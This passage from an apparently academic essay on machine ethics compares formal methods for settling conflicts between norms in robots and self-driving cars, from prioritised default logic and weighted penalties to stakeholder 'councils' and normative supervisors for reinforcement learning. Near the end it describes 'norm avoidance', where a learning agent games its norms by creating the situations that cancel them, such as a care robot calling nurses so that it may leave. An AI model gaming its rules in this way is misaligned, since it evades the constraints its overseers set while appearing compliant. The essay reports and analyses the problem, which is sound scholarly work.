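
Hume's principle concerns justification, and it leaves open whether a machine trained on examples would behave well. Children also learn much of how to behave from examples. A designer can also get from data to obligations by adding a norm, such as "the robot ought to do what most experienced nurses would do". The robot can then infer from the data what nurses would do, treat that as its obligation, and act without asking anyone. The data cannot establish the added norm, so someone has to adopt and defend it. This part of Peterson's argument holds, but it again concerns a decision that people can make at design time.

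The principle also creates a difficulty for his own proposal. Suppose the robot asks a nurse, who tells it to stay. Her instruction is a fact, and it creates an obligation only if there is also a norm that the robot ought to follow her instructions. Hume's principle therefore gives no reason to prefer a live answer to a recorded one. The live answer is better because the nurse can look at this patient, whom the nurses in the data never met.

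### Asking people who do not know either

Peterson acknowledges that people often don't know what to do when their obligations conflict, and he thinks this strengthens the case for interaction. But it could just as easily weaken that case, because if the nurse is as uncertain as the robot, asking her delays the decision and may not improve it.

His 2024 article suggests a reply. He argues that an ethical dilemma has no unique solution, because every option sacrifices some value or principle, so he isn't relying on the nurse to find the right answer. She needs to know what will be sacrificed and why. A choice is justified if one can explain it by appealing to values that it would be unreasonable to disregard, even if one can't prove it right and other reasonable people would have chosen differently. But a program could also record which value it sacrificed and for which other value. Peterson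 therefore needs another reason why the explanation should come from a person, and he looks for it in the connection between ethics and responsibility.

He also argues, more ambitiously, that if artificial intelligence deals only with questions that have exact answers and precise methods for finding them, it cannot solve ethical dilemmas, which have no exact answers. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that mathematics cannot be reduced to following recipes, and he asks how ethics could be. But their result only rules out having one procedure that answers every mathematical question, and programs still prove many theorems. Similarly, even if no recipe covers all of ethics, a robot might deal with most conflicts on a ward and call a nurse for the rest.

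## Can a ranking of norms settle the conflict without a person?

If most conflicts on the ward were like the one at Peterson's junction, where one norm clearly takes priority at each stage, a nurse would get few calls. A designer can write down these priorities in advance, and a program can then use them to reach a verdict with nobody present. The best-known system for this is prioritised default logic, which Horty applies to norms in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012).

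### Norms that defeat other norms

A default rule supports its conclusion unless something counts against it. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the usual example: if something is a bird, and one can assume that it is not a penguin, conclude that it can fly. Horty treats each norm as a default rule and adds a priority ordering, which may leave some pairs of norms unranked. He then looks for sets of norms that an agent could reasonably act on together. Given a candidate set, one checks every norm in the rule book for three things:

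- Triggering: the facts, together with what the candidate set requires, satisfy the norm's condition.
- Conflict: the facts, together with what the candidate set requires, rule out what this norm requires.
- Defeat: some higher-ranked norm is also triggered, and the agent cannot comply with both.

A candidate set is acceptable if it contains exactly the norms that are triggered and free of conflict and defeat. Horty also excludes sets in which norms trigger each other in a circle with no support from the facts. The facts and an acceptable set together imply a set of conclusions, which logicians call an extension. A rule book can have one extension, several, or occasionally none.

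Suppose the designer ranks the norms at the junction, from highest to lowest, as stop for the pedestrian (norm 4), obey the officer (norm 3), stop at the red light (norm 2) and follow the itinerary by going straight (norm 1). The program can then work out what the car ought to do without human input. When the pedestrian is in the way, the facts trigger all four norms. Norm 4 defeats norm 3, norm 3 defeats norm 2, and all of them defeat norm 1. The only acceptable set contains norm 4 alone, so the car ought to stop. Once the pedestrian has crossed, nothing triggers norm 4. The only acceptable set now contains norm 3, so the car ought to turn right even though the light is still red.

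Oddly, norm 2 drops out of this calculation although it agrees with the verdict. Norm 3 is triggered and outranks it, which is enough to defeat it even though norm 3 has itself lost. This is harmless here because norm 4 also requires the car to stop. But if norm 4 only forbade turning right, norm 3 would lose to it and still defeat norm 2, which would still defeat norm 1. The car would then have an obligation not to turn but none to stop at the red light. A designer can make the car stop in this case, without changing the ranking, by changing the definition so that a norm that has lost can no longer defeat others.

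### The more specific, the later or the higher

Ranking norms pair by pair is slow. A rule book with 1,000 norms has 499,500 pairs. Designers therefore often borrow general principles from law that produce a ranking from facts about the norms themselves. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list the three most common in systems of interacting software agents, along with their Latin names:

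- *Lex specialis*: the more specific norm prevails.
- *Lex posterior*: the later norm prevails.
- *Lex superior*: the norm from the higher authority prevails.

Specificity would have settled the conflict between the care robot's three norms in favour of calling a nurse, but the principles can disagree. In a standard example from research on legal reasoning, devised by Thomas Gordon, a creditor has taken possession of a ship as security for a loan but has not filed the paperwork. Possession secures the claim against other creditors under the American Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires filing. The Code is later, so *lex posterior* favours the creditor. The other two principles favour the other creditors, because the Act is federal rather than state law and deals specifically with ships.

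Olson and colleagues built their calculus for a machine that takes instructions from people who change their minds. For example, your sister might have told you weeks ago not to help her cook, but now she asks you to help her cook these vegetables. The calculus stores what she said and when, separately from what the machine infers she wants now. Most of the inferences rely on inheritance, so if you must wear a helmet on a bike, you must also wear head protection on a bike at night. Prohibitions pass in the opposite direction, from the general to the specific, so a ban on cooking vegetables is also a ban on cooking peppers. Each inference is a default that a later contradictory statement can defeat.

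The order of the statements therefore matters. If your sister first forbids you to cook vegetables and later tells you to help her cook them, the calculus treats the second statement as an exception. You must help her, but you still may not cook vegetables by yourself. If she says the same two things in the opposite order, the prohibition cancels the obligation completely, even though the obligation is more specific. A legal maxim gives the opposite result, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. Both results are reasonable, because a legislature that passes a general law has often forgotten the special one, whereas your sister probably remembers her earlier request.

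Olson and colleagues call *lex specialis* a red herring. They argue that when the more specific norm prevails regardless of order, the norms were never in conflict. For example, you can obey both "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" by cooking something else. In twelve theorems, they show that the calculus gives the result they want for each kind of clash between obligations, prohibitions and statements that something is optional. The calculus thus automates the whole step from a stream of statements to a consistent set of current norms, whereas some earlier systems require someone to edit old norms.

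It achieves this partly by assuming that nobody holds inconsistent normative beliefs. On this assumption, a speaker whose statements contradict each other has either changed her mind or said something earlier from which the machine inferred too much. This is a sensible way to interpret instructions in a kitchen, but it rules out a sincere conflict like Agamemnon's. The calculus also covers only one speaker or institution at a time. Olson's later thesis adds a way to estimate which norms a whole population believes in.

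The calculus cannot handle the junction, for two reasons. First, it recognises a conflict only when overlapping behaviours have inconsistent statuses, such as obligatory and forbidden, whereas the car has two obligations to do different things. A designer could get round this by rewriting norm 4 as a prohibition on driving on. Second, the rule book is older than the officer's signal, so if the designer entered both as a single stream of statements, the order to turn right would count as a later exception to the prohibition, and the car would be obliged to turn into the pedestrian. The officer's signal does not repeal the rule about pedestrians in the way that your sister's new wishes replace her old ones.

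### Norms that nobody has ranked

Marcus's article on dilemmas includes a case in which none of these principles helps. Identical twins are in danger, and a rescuer can save only one. The norm to save one twin and the norm to save the other are equally specific, old and authoritative. In Horty's system neither norm defeats the other, so there are two acceptable sets and two extensions, one for each twin.

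Horty describes two ways of deriving obligations from several extensions. On the first account, an agent ought to do whatever appears in at least one extension. The rescuer then ought to save the first twin and ought to save the second, but has no obligation to save both, because no extension contains both. Van Fraassen's and Nair's theories imply the same. On the second account, an agent ought to do only what follows from every extension, so the rescuer's one obligation is to save one twin or the other, as on Brink's view. Olson gives the usual names for these accounts, credulous for the first and sceptical for the second. The sceptical account is easier for a program to work with, since it never produces conflicting obligations. But neither account gives a rescue robot a reason to go to one twin before the other.

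A coin toss would do for the twins. But a program that tosses a coin whenever two norms are unranked will sometimes toss one when it shouldn't. Two norms can be unranked because they are equally important, because they are too different to compare, or because the designer forgot about that pair. The logic treats all these cases alike, so the program would toss a coin for Sartre's student too. It would also toss one between a patient's safety and the visiting hours if the designer had forgotten to rank them.

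Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, prefer to leave such conflicts openly unsolved. They start from three logics by Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz for acts that one norm requires and another forbids. The act counts as forbidden in the pessimistic logic, obligatory in the optimistic logic, and neither in the neutral logic. Sophocles' Antigone faces such a conflict, because the ruler of Thebes forbids her brother's burial and the gods require her to bury him. In the neutral logic, burying him has the same status as going for a walk. Glavaničová and Pascucci object that if a conflict looks like an indifferent choice, nobody has a reason to improve the norms that led to it.

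Their own logic has a fourth value, "conflicting", and records the source of each norm. The sources have a ranking, which may be incomplete. When the program combines two sources, it uses the value from the preferred source if they are ranked, and otherwise marks the act as conflicting. In Antigone's case, they assume that divine and human law cannot be compared, so burying her brother is both obligatory and forbidden. The logic records this conflict without causing a deontic explosion. They compare recording the conflict to the work of an engineer who finds that a program sends incompatible instructions to a self-driving car. The engineer should report the inconsistency even before anyone knows how to fix it.

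A ranking of sources cannot settle a conflict between two norms from the same source, as when someone promises to meet two friends in different places at the same time. Glavaničová and Pascucci conclude that one must then either revise the source or add a rule for conflicts within it. The twins case is also of this kind, since both norms come from one principle about saving lives.

Ranking whole sources also has a serious drawback. When two sources are ranked, the logic takes every value from the higher one, even where that source neither requires nor forbids the act. Suppose Antigone ranks the gods above the city, and the gods don't care whether she pays taxes to Thebes. Paying taxes then becomes neutral, although the city requires it. Similarly, if a designer ranked police officers above the highway code in this way, a single hand signal would suspend every rule the officer hadn't mentioned.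 Horty's system avoids this because a higher norm overrides only those lower norms that are incompatible with it.

### Three officers and a window

Even a complete ranking can leave open what an agent should do. In a puzzle that goes back to Horty, a soldier receives orders from three officers. The Captain, who ranks lowest, wants the heating on. The Major wants the window open. The Colonel, who ranks highest, wants the window closed if the heating is on. The soldier can obey any two of these orders, but not all three.

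*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren, van der Torre and Villata, 2019) compares three procedures that logicians have proposed for ranked norms: Greedy, Reduction and Optimization. Each produces a different verdict for the soldier.

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, as long as it doesn't contradict earlier conclusions. At the start the heating is off, so the Colonel's order does not yet apply. The highest-ranked order that does apply is the Major's, so Greedy concludes that the window should be open. It then applies the Captain's order and concludes that the heating should be on. This triggers the Colonel's order, but Greedy cannot apply it because it contradicts the earlier conclusion that the window should be open.

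Reduction starts with a guess at the outcome. It treats each norm whose condition holds in that outcome as unconditional, applies these norms from the highest rank down, and accepts the guess if the result matches it. Suppose the guess is that the heating is on and the window is closed. All three orders then apply. The Colonel's order requires the window to be closed, the Major's order is dropped because it contradicts the Colonel's, and the Captain's order requires the heating to be on. The result matches the guess, and no other guess passes this test.

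Optimization first selects which norms to follow by going down the ranking and keeping each one that the agent can obey together with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heating is off, and then the Major's. It drops the Captain's, because with the heating on the soldier could not obey the other two. The window should therefore be open, and the soldier leaves the heating off.

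| Procedure | Heating | Window | Officer disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Open | Colonel |
| Reduction | On | Closed | Major |
| Optimization | Off | Open | Captain |

Liao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by translating the procedures into formal argumentation, in which a program builds chains of reasoning for and against a conclusion and compares their strength. The chain for closing the window uses the Captain's order to turn the heating on and then the Colonel's order to close the window. The chain for opening it uses only the Major's order. If a chain is as strong as its weakest link, the chain for closing has only a Captain's authority and the Major's order overrides it, which is the result Greedy gives. If a chain is as strong as its last link, the chain for closing has a Colonel's authority and overrides the Major's order, which is the result Reduction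 gives.

Horty's definitions give the same verdict as Reduction. If the heating is on, the Colonel's order is triggered and defeats the Major's. No order defeats the Captain's, because each of the higher orders, taken alone, is compatible with it. But Olson's thesis describes prioritised default logic with an algorithm that always applies the highest-ranked rule currently available, and that algorithm gives Greedy's verdict for the soldier. An engineer implementing "prioritised default logic" could therefore get either result, depending on which description she followed.

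Jörg Hansen, whose work Optimization follows, gives an example with the same structure in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (2008). You are going to a party. An acquaintance wants you to have a drink, your best friend wants you to drive, and your mother, who matters most, wants you not to drive if you drink. Under Greedy, you drink and drive. Under Reduction, you drink and leave your friend without a driver. Under Optimization, you drive and stay sober, which is surely right.

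Optimization's verdict is also the most reasonable one if the soldier aims to disobey only the most junior officer possible. Reduction has some support too, because the Captain's order is compatible with the Colonel's. It may seem unfair to ignore the Captain's order for the sake of the Major, whose order conflicts with the Colonel's once the heating is on. Greedy is the hardest to defend, because it disobeys the most senior officer when the soldier could easily have obeyed him. It is also the procedure a programmer is most likely to write without thinking, since it applies the best available rule at each step.

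### Weights instead of ranks

Another approach gives each norm a numerical weight and chooses the course of action that minimizes the total weight of the norms broken. If the Captain's order weighs 1, the Major's 2 and the Colonel's 3, the soldier does best to disobey the Captain, which is the same result as under Optimization. Weights can also account for uncertainty, which a plain ranking leaves out.

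Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use weights to control a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has four norms:

- Keep the rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Avoid damage to yourself (weight 200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

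At each time step the robot can suspend any norm for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The penalty shrinks by 1 per cent with each later step, so suspending a norm of weight 1 adds 1 now, 0.99 at the next step and 0.9801 at the step after that. The program uses the probability of each event to plan for the lowest expected total penalty.

In one test, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. Leaving the room dirty for those three steps carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming the puddle carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another test, the floor has broken glass on it, and at each step the person has a one in eight chance of walking in and getting hurt. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

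In the last test, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. The call has a 0.8 probability of still going on when the robot arrives one step later, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 = 3.96. Once the robot has given the warning, it can leave the glass there forever, for a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

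That verdict depends on the discount as much as on the weights. If costs shrank by 0.1 per cent per step instead of 1 per cent, leaving the glass forever would cost 1,000, and the robot ought to vacuum even though it would damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable. They do it mainly for mathematical convenience, so that an endless series of violations has a finite cost.

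Weights also commit the designer to exchange rates between norm violations. With these numbers, 8,000 rude interruptions are as bad as one injury, and the robot should accept damage to prevent a one-off risk of injury only if the risk is greater than one in 200. A strict ranking would have it accept damage to prevent any such risk, however small. Neither policy is obviously right, but strict ranking becomes absurd when almost every act carries some tiny risk to somebody. Ross would have objected to the weights, since he denied that obligations add up by a known rule, and these add up only because Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the numbers 1, 5, 200 and 40,000.

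Two procedures can also disagree when they use the same weights. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) consider a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right to let the vehicle pass. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if there is a cyclist on that side. The car has no belief about whether there is a cyclist. Their method assumes the worst case. Moving right could violate the norm with weight 2, while staying put always violates the norm with weight 1, so the car stays put.

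Kasenberg and Scheutz's method would use the probability that a cyclist is there. If that were one in ten, moving right would have an expected cost of 0.2, and the car ought to move. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possibilities because these need not be equally likely. That is a good reason when nobody knows the probabilities, but if they are known, planning for the worst case could delay an ambulance because of a cyclist who is almost certainly not there.

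They also show how to avoid the clash by rewriting the norms in terms of what the car believes. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. These conditions can never both hold, so the norms need no ranking. But the designer has still given the cyclist priority, now through the conditions instead of the weights.

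Computation limits both methods. The running time of Kasenberg and Scheutz's program grows exponentially with the number of norms, so it is impractical even for sets of moderate size. Engesser and Ciabattoni can efficiently translate the decision into a standard optimisation problem, for which fast solvers exist, when the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true.

### Who ranks the rankings?

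All these systems can settle conflicts at run time without a person, but each needs a ranking or weights first. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot needs its norms and weights in advance. Engesser and Ciabattoni have the system's designer specify the norms, and note that when several norms interact, someone must choose weights that reflect the right priorities. A designer can also learn a ranking from ethicists or stakeholders, or build one from past decisions, but then its content comes from those people.

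Higher-order norms, or norms about other norms, could reduce the input needed from people. Engesser and Ciabattoni allow norms such as "if drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden too". Horty lets norms rank other norms. In the ship case, *lex posterior* becomes a default rule that ranks the Commercial Code above the Ship Mortgage Act, and *lex superior* becomes a default rule that ranks the Act above the Code. If a further norm ranks authority above date, the program can derive that *lex superior* defeats *lex posterior*, that the Act therefore defeats the Code, and that the creditor has not secured the claim. Nobody has to compare the two statutes, and the same few norms will settle thousands of other cases.

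This seems to lead to a regress. If another norm ranked date above authority, the program would need yet another norm to choose between the two. The regress is short in practice, because a rule book is finite and at some point one ranking has no rival. But the lack of a written rival does not make that ranking correct. Applying the principles to themselves doesn't help either. The test of date favors the most recently adopted principle, and the test of authority favors the one with the highest source, so the program would first need a way to choose between the tests.

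The choice of procedure is harder to hand over to the program than the ranking. The designer could add a norm that requires the program to use Optimization, but that norm has no effect until some procedure applies it. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895, in a dialogue in which the Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers, including the premise that the conclusion follows from the others, and still does not draw the conclusion. Someone therefore has to build at least one procedure into the program itself.

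The person who makes this choice can do so long before the machine meets its first conflict, and may not notice making it. Someone who had ranked the Colonel above the Major and the Major above the Captain would naturally think there was nothing left to decide.

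## How do proposals for autonomous ethical machines settle conflicts?

A machine that settles conflicts of obligation with nobody present needs norms and a way of choosing between them, and proposals differ in where they get these. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use cases on which ethicists agree. Their systems MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth learn a principle for weighing duties from these cases and then apply it to new ones. Other proposals take their norms from a device's stakeholders or from the law, and some use norms to train an agent that learns by trial and error.

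### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons first considered a machine that would maximise net pleasure, an approach that is easy to program. As Hooker and Kim recount in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, the Andersons moved away from this approach because it would sacrifice one person whenever that did enough good for others. They turned instead to Ross's prima facie obligations and applied them to health care.

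In one of their cases, a doctor has prescribed a medicine that will make a patient slightly more comfortable if she takes it at a particular time. The system reminds her, and she doesn't want it. The system can notify the person overseeing her care or leave her alone. Three duties are relevant, and each option gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each of them:

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
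|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Following two biomedical ethicists, the Andersons take "don't notify" as the correct answer. Compared with notifying, it loses 2 points on doing good and gains 4 on autonomy, so the program learns from this case that the gain outweighs the loss. It learns other trade-offs from further cases, each with scores and a correct answer. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning, to look for a general logical rule that fits all the examples. Under the rule it found, a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

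This rule uses thresholds instead of weights. If a confused patient refuses a medicine that would only make her more comfortable, the worker should accept her refusal, but if refusing it would harm her, the worker should challenge her decision. If her decision is fully autonomous, the rule gives no reason to challenge it, however great the harm.

The method partly resembles Ross's own. He called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people the data of ethics, but he denied that verdicts on particular cases follow from general principles. The Andersons are assuming that within a narrow field such as medication reminders, ethicists' verdicts follow a pattern that a program can find.

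Hooker and Kim think the method depends too heavily on intuition. They object that an intuition isn't an argument, and that in experiments, people's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of the situation. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions don't differ significantly from other people's. The evidence for this last claim is weak because, as they concede in a footnote, the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and doesn't study their intuitions directly. They also argue that since engineers build self-driving cars to reduce human error, it makes little sense to rely on human intuition to program the cars. But a driving error such as missing a red light isn't an error of moral intuition.

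The Andersons hold that machines should not be allowed to decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim's best objection is that a machine may have to, because not choosing is itself a choice. A medication reminder can leave the decision to a nurse, but a car approaching two pedestrians can't. A designer could follow the Andersons' advice by keeping machines out of jobs where such cases are common, but would have to know in advance which jobs those are.

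Hooker and Kim also criticise the scores for autonomy. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager, sending her to prison, to satisfy the media and boost its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people profit. This is a good objection to adding up scores across people, but the rule that the Andersons' program learned doesn't add up scores. A program could also learn a rule against such testimony, whatever the benefit, if some of its training cases had thousands of beneficiaries.

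Their own proposal tests the reasons for an action instead of relying on intuitions about cases. A rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this" passes only if one can rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted on them. Stealing a watch because one wants it and can get away with it fails the test, since if everyone did this, shops would lock up their watches and nobody could get away with it.

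The test can exclude a plan, but it doesn't rank the plans that pass. A rescuer could save either of two identical twins and pass, but the test gives no reason to choose one. The test also works only if someone describes the agent's reasons correctly. Hooker and Kim's example is an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If his reasons were really that specific, he would pass, because so few drivers would share them. He fails because his real reason is that he is in a hurry. A programmer who described the reasons too narrowly could get almost any rule through the test.

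### A council of stakeholders

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes that a machine should represent everyone with a stake in it, such as its owner, its manufacturer and the legal system. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and a program argues on that stakeholder's behalf. These programs form a "moral council" that advises the machine, as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio.

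Liao and colleagues give the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The family's norms require the house to tell the parents and then not to call the police. The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law's norms require the house to call the police. Each norm also serves certain values, which Liao and colleagues assume are ranked, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. The case for calling the police serves legality and health, while the case against serves every value except legality.

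They consider two ways to compare these sets of values. The "democratic" test asks whether every value in one set has a match in the other that ranks at least as high. Calling the police wins this test because nothing in the other set matches legality. The "elitist" test asks whether every value in one set ranks at least as high as some value in the other. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so each passes against the other and they tie. As with the soldier and his three officers, the verdict depends on a technical choice that most people affected by it would never hear about.

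The later version, which Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Jiminy Advisor*, has no general ranking of values or stakeholders. Nor do the stakeholders vote. The program first checks whether the stakeholders' norms, taken separately, lead to incompatible obligations. If they do, it tries three steps in turn, stopping when the conflict disappears:

1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments together and works out which sets of arguments can stand against the rest.
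2. It pools their norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
3. It applies rules about which stakeholder prevails in this kind of situation.

The main example is a smart speaker that collects recordings of its users and has found evidence of a grave threat to society. There are six norms:

- Law: the speaker should comply with the law.
- Law: a company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
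- User: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy.
- User: a device that finds a grave threat should report it to the authorities.
- Manufacturer: a device that finds such a threat should collect data without users' explicit permission.
- Manufacturer: being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there.

Liao and colleagues also specify which conclusions clash. In their example, protecting privacy clashes with complying with the law, reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission. Collecting data without permission also clashes with complying with the law and the GDPR.

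Taken separately, the law's norms favour compliance, the manufacturer's favour collecting data, and the user's favour privacy, because the argument for privacy defeats the argument for reporting. These three recommendations all conflict with one another. The first step leaves two possibilities: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy. Complying with the law is ruled out because each possibility includes an argument that defeats it.

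The second step makes the conflict worse. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR combine into a new argument for complying with the GDPR, which neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. There are now three possibilities:

- Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat.
- Collect data without permission, and report the threat.
- Comply with the GDPR, and protect privacy.

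The third step settles the conflict with two priority rules. The law takes priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data, and over the user when there is a grave threat. These rules leave only the first possibility, so the speaker reports the threat.

The obligation to report comes from the user's norms, even though the law prevailed over the user. The law's priority removed the user's argument for privacy, which was the only thing defeating the user's argument for reporting. The verdict is also rather strange, because the speaker must comply with a data protection regulation and give up protecting privacy. This follows from Liao and colleagues' stipulation that complying with the law and protecting privacy are incompatible. The people who list the clashes therefore influence the verdict as much as those who write the norms, and may attract less scrutiny.

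Pooling norms can also resolve a conflict without giving one stakeholder priority over another. In a variant of the example, the law permits companies doing business legally in Norway not to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to comply with the GDPR. Permissions override obligations in this system because they represent exceptions. Together, the permission and the norm about registration defeat the arguments for protecting privacy and for collecting data. The speaker then complies with the law and reports the threat.

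The third step, when needed, relies on rules that Liao and colleagues assume are given. According to the 2019 article, certification authorities would supply values and priorities when they approved a machine for sale. The later system prevents a stakeholder from using its own opinion of the situation to give itself priority.

When a conflict survives all three steps, the program may either leave the machine free to choose among its available actions or pass on the obligations from some of the possibilities that don't conflict with each other. Liao and colleagues say they cannot give a definitive answer on how to choose these. The first option treats an unresolved moral conflict as an ordinary free choice, which Glavaničová and Pascucci objected to in the neutral logic.

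A University of Luxembourg project page calls this system the Autonomous Jiminy. The name is accurate in that the system needs no stakeholder input at run time, because the stakeholders have all given their views beforehand. Users might get an "off" switch, but it would disconnect only the adviser, and the machine would then act without the adviser's constraints.

### Leaving disputes to the law

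In the smart speaker, the law is one stakeholder among several. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright would think this gives the law too little authority. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, she follows Kant in holding that when people dispute their rights, nobody may impose a private ethical judgement on the others, and only a legitimate public authority can settle the dispute. She therefore wants "rightful machines", which respect the authority of legitimate law.

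Kant also claimed that duties cannot conflict. Wright thinks this is false as a description of the law. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs and another may forbid stopping in front of military bases. The two laws conflict if a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. She interprets Kant's claim as a demand that the laws people enforce be made consistent. She is therefore dissatisfied with logics that contain conflicts without resolving them. She writes that they treat contradictions "like icebergs around which reasoning proceeds gingerly", without requiring anyone to decide which law should give way.

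Her alternative uses answer set programming, in which a program lists every consistent set of conclusions (an "answer set") that the rules and facts support. In her main example, one law requires a court to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. If a programmer writes "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", both exceptions apply and the program produces no verdict.

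Wright instead gives each law an open-ended exception, so that it applies unless something qualifies it. The program then finds three answer sets:

- Punish the minor, and qualify the law about minors.
- Do not punish her, and qualify the law about killing.
- Qualify both laws, and reach no verdict on punishment.

She also requires that there be a ruling, which eliminates the third. The remaining two show which law has to yield for each verdict, which is more informative than a report of a conflict or a verdict without an explanation. However, the list could become long, because the number of combinations of qualifications doubles with each additional rule. Ten rules would give 1,024 combinations to check, although consistency would eliminate many of them.

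Wright then shows how to revise the law, using a shooting in self-defence. The rule against murder forbids the shooting and the rule on self-defence permits it, so there are again two answer sets. Criminal law has long held that self-defence justifies a killing, so she writes that exception into the rule against murder, and the program then produces a single verdict. She keeps the open-ended exception in case a later defendant pleads insanity or necessity.

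The case of the minor has no such settled answer. Wright requires the program to select exactly one answer set but gives no rule for selecting it. If the program took the first one it found, the minor's punishment would depend on the order of the search. Kant's argument gives a strong reason against this, and also against letting the programmer choose, since either would replace a public ruling with a private decision. This suggests that a court or legislature should decide. That works for punishment, but a car that has reached the stop sign in front of the base needs a decision before any court could rule.

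### Training an agent to comply

In a fourth approach, a reinforcement-learning agent tries out actions and gradually learns which ones bring the most reward. Without constraints, it would break any norm if doing so brought more reward. Neufeld and colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor" in 2021 to prevent this, and *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes how it works. The supervisor translates the agent's situation and the norms into defeasible rules, and a theorem prover works out what follows from them. The supervisor then removes the actions that don't comply, and the agent chooses from the rest.

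The translation also constrains the agent to one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action effectively forbids all the others. At Peterson's junction, this constraint would supply the missing fact that a car cannot turn and stand still at once.

Removing actions that break norms leaves the agent with no options if every available action breaks one. Building the norms into the agent's training can avoid this. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes a later agent of Neufeld's that finds out after each step whether it has violated a norm, and learns to seek reward while giving compliance priority. In principle, such an agent can still act when full compliance is impossible, by taking the action it expects to involve the least violation. But someone must decide how to measure violations. If the agent only counts them, interrupting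 a phone call is as bad as letting someone step on broken glass.

Alternatively, a designer can turn the moral judgement into a number and combine it with the reward, as Alcaraz and colleagues did in an earlier system called AJAR. If the designer simply adds the two numbers, the agent will break a norm whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. For example, a delivery robot with a penalty of 10 for speeding would speed for an extra reward of 12. Giving compliance priority prevents this, but it may make the agent give up a very large benefit to avoid a trivial violation.

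Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, combines reinforcement learning with advisers like those in the Jiminy. For each norm, the advisers consider arguments that it doesn't apply in the current situation, and counterarguments. For instance, a ban on stopping in the road might not apply when a pedestrian is in the way. The agent learns from the advisers' judgements. People often have to write the norms and exceptions by hand, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind the advisers' decisions.

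He also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms by bringing about the situations that defeat them. His tests distinguish these cases from ones where something else brings the situation about. Suppose a care robot must stay with a patient at risk of falling unless a nurse is present. If it gets more reward for work elsewhere, it may learn to call a nurse whenever it wants to leave. It would never break the norm, but each call would take a nurse away from other work. Any system that settles conflicts through exceptions gives a learning agent this opportunity, and counting violations would not reveal the problem.

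### The case for leaving people out at run time

The best argument for these systems is that people can make better decisions beforehand than while a machine waits. A car may have less than a second to act, too little time for a passenger to answer, so it would follow its default anyway. It would be better if whoever chose that default had thought about the conflict itself. Liao and colleagues suggest that in a self-driving car, their program could keep improving its recommendation through the successive steps until a deadline.

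A manufacturer cannot supply a person to represent each stakeholder in every speaker it sells. Even if it could, two representatives might give different answers in identical cases, whereas a program with fixed rules would treat those cases alike. Hooker and Kim's evidence that irrelevant details influence people's intuitions therefore supports the case for autonomy, and it counts against asking a tired nurse at least as much as against asking ethicists beforehand. But consistency is valuable only if the rule is good, because a bad rule installed in a million speakers repeats the same mistake in all of them, whereas the mistakes of separate people would at least vary.

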